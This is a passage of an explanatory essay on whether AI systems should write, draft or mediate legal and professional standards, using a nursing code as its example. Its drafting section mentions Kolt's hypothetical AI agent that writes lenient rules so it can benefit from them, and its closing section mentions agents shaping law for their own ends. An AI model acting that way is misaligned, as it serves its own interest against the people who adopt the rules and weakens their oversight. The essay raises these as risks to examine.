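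Sliwa's reply works well for a single verdict, but less well for a whole profession. If every panel defers for twenty years, there may be nobody left who can tell when the adviser is wrong. Satterthwaite similarly worries about judges losing their skills. A more reliable adviser would not restore the missing understanding, and would make deferring more tempting. An adviser that explained its advice well could help, if people worked through the explanation.

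### Who should write the standards?

A standard binds everyone on the ward before anyone has done anything wrong. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that obeying a law one has prescribed to oneself is freedom. The argument from self-government builds on this idea:

1. Adults are equals, so knowing better does not by itself entitle anyone to impose rules on others.
2. They disagree about which rules are best, but need common ones anyway.
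3. The fair solution is to give those whom the rules bind a say, directly or through representatives they can remove.
4. A machine that set the standards would take this say away, even if it chose better rules.

One can object that hardly any nurses have written any of their professional code. Committees write it, and patients, who have at least as much at stake, may have even less influence. Legislatures also leave some important decisions to experts, such as setting interest rates. "Authorship" therefore has to mean something weaker than writing the text, perhaps that people can question a rule, change it and take back the power to make it. On those terms, a legislature could let a machine choose how loud a pump's alarm should be. It would be much harder to justify letting a machine decide how much risk patients should bear to save money.

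Even if a model could predict perfectly how nurses and patients would vote on a new code, the nursing council should still hold the vote, for the same reason that no country replaces its elections with opinion polls, however accurate. A poll finds out what people would choose, but it doesn't authorise anyone to act on the result. People may also change their minds once they know that the decision is theirs. Because better systems would not weaken this argument, it is a stronger reason for human control than any argument based on current error rates.

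Mistakes in standards are also harder to correct than mistakes in verdicts. If the program misreads a log, someone can find the error by comparing its verdict with the code, but a verdict that correctly applies a mistaken code will pass the same check. For example, if the code required a response to every alarm within one minute on wards where nobody can respond that fast, an audit that compared verdicts with the code would not detect the problem.

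Automation could make such a rule last longer. Crootof warns of technological–legal lock-in, in which technology makes the law harder to change. Judges whom Satterthwaite consulted wondered whether law that develops through their decisions would stagnate. Huq also says that human decisions can leave room for the law to develop, but he thinks institutions can provide that room without giving individuals a right to a human decision.

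Kolt adds that many AI agents are likely to depend on a few underlying models. If the same model drafts the nursing code and judges nurses under it, it may fail to detect its own mistakes. Enforcement can also become too complete. Some nurses now quietly work around a bad rule, and a sensible manager who sees this asks what is wrong with the rule. If a program detected and punished every breach, the nurses would stop, and the manager might never learn that the rule was bad.

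Human lawmakers also leave bad rules in force for decades, so involving people does not guarantee that bad rules get fixed. Better systems could weaken this argument by finding harmful rules sooner. For example, a program could report that patients on the busiest wards do worse when nurses follow the code exactly. But people would still have to decide whether this was a reason to change the rule, and they would need criticism from sources other than the model that wrote it.

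### Finding conflicts and drafting rules

People can keep the power to adopt standards and still give machines much of the work. Looking for inconsistencies is the least controversial task to hand over. A program could compare the nursing code with every hospital's staffing policy and list the wards where following one means breaking the other. Finding a conflict doesn't settle whether to change the code or hire more nurses, so a council can use the list without accepting anyone's values.

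Drafting gives the machine more influence. Kolt recounts that a Brazilian city government used AI to draft legislation in 2023. A councillor in Porto Alegre had ChatGPT write a law about water meters, which he proposed, and he told his colleagues only after they had voted for it. They had the same power over it as over any other bill, but they couldn't ask how the wording had come about. The United Arab Emirates has announced plans to use AI to draft national legislation, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations.

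A council could reduce the influence of a single draft by asking for several that make different trade-offs, for example one that puts patient safety first and another that protects nurses from impossible demands. It should also consider what the drafter, or whoever controls it, might gain. Kolt imagines an AI agent that writes lenient rules for online transactions so that it can make such transactions itself. He also gives a real example, in which several of Anthropic's Claude models contributed to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, and in many cases supplied the first draft of the text. A hospital program therefore should not be the only author of the rules on when programs may judge nurses.

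### Mediating between groups

The best-known experiment on mediation is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in free discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process had several steps:

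1. Each member wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose among the drafts.
4. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements incorporated minority criticisms while respecting the majority's view.

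A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, but a machine that only equalled human mediators could still be useful, because it can serve thousands of groups at once. The harder problem is that agreement doesn't make a standard good. Five nurses might agree on a code that is bad for patients, who were not in the group. A group can also agree by choosing vague words. If nurses and managers settle on "respond to alarms appropriately", whoever judges the next case will have to resolve their disagreement.

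Later projects have moved from small groups to whole towns. In 2025, Bowling Green in Kentucky invited residents to propose and vote on ideas for the area's future, and Google's Jigsaw unit used language models to summarise the results. Nearly 8,000 people took part, submitting about 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes. Because they volunteered, they may not represent other residents.

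A related method shows where people disagree instead of seeking a single statement. For *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans about personalised chatbots and generated five statements to represent the range of their views. Of the 100, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented by the statements. In a 2025 sequel, Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia applied the approach to ideas for improving a city and to reviews of medicines. For the nursing code, this could be more honest than a consensus, since the council would see that night nurses and managers want different things and would have to choose openly.

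Better models would make all of these roles more useful, and none of the roles conflicts with self-government as long as people can reject the machine's proposals. The risk is that this power to reject becomes a formality, as it can when a panel is given a finished draft to approve.

### When machines make law faster than people can follow

Kolt is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI agents that generally outperform people at cognitive tasks. He doesn't claim to know when it will arrive. He thinks such agents could produce rules that change too quickly for people to know them, that people cannot understand, or that demand more care than any human can give. If the rules adapted to each situation in real time, they would also stop being general and public, and Kolt says they would no longer be law.

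A nursing code that changed every hour in response to ward data might prevent more overdoses than a printed one, but a nurse on shift could not know what it required of her, and a panel could hardly blame her for breaking it. This objection gets stronger as systems improve, since only a very capable system could write such a code.

Some scholars Kolt discusses would give AI agents legal rights and duties, partly because they think this would make people safer. Kolt warns that doing so could also help the agents shape the law for their own ends, as corporations sometimes have. Even without such rights, people might gradually lose the ability to take part in a legal system they no longer understand. For example, a nursing council might keep the formal power to repeal the machine's code long after losing the staff who could write another.
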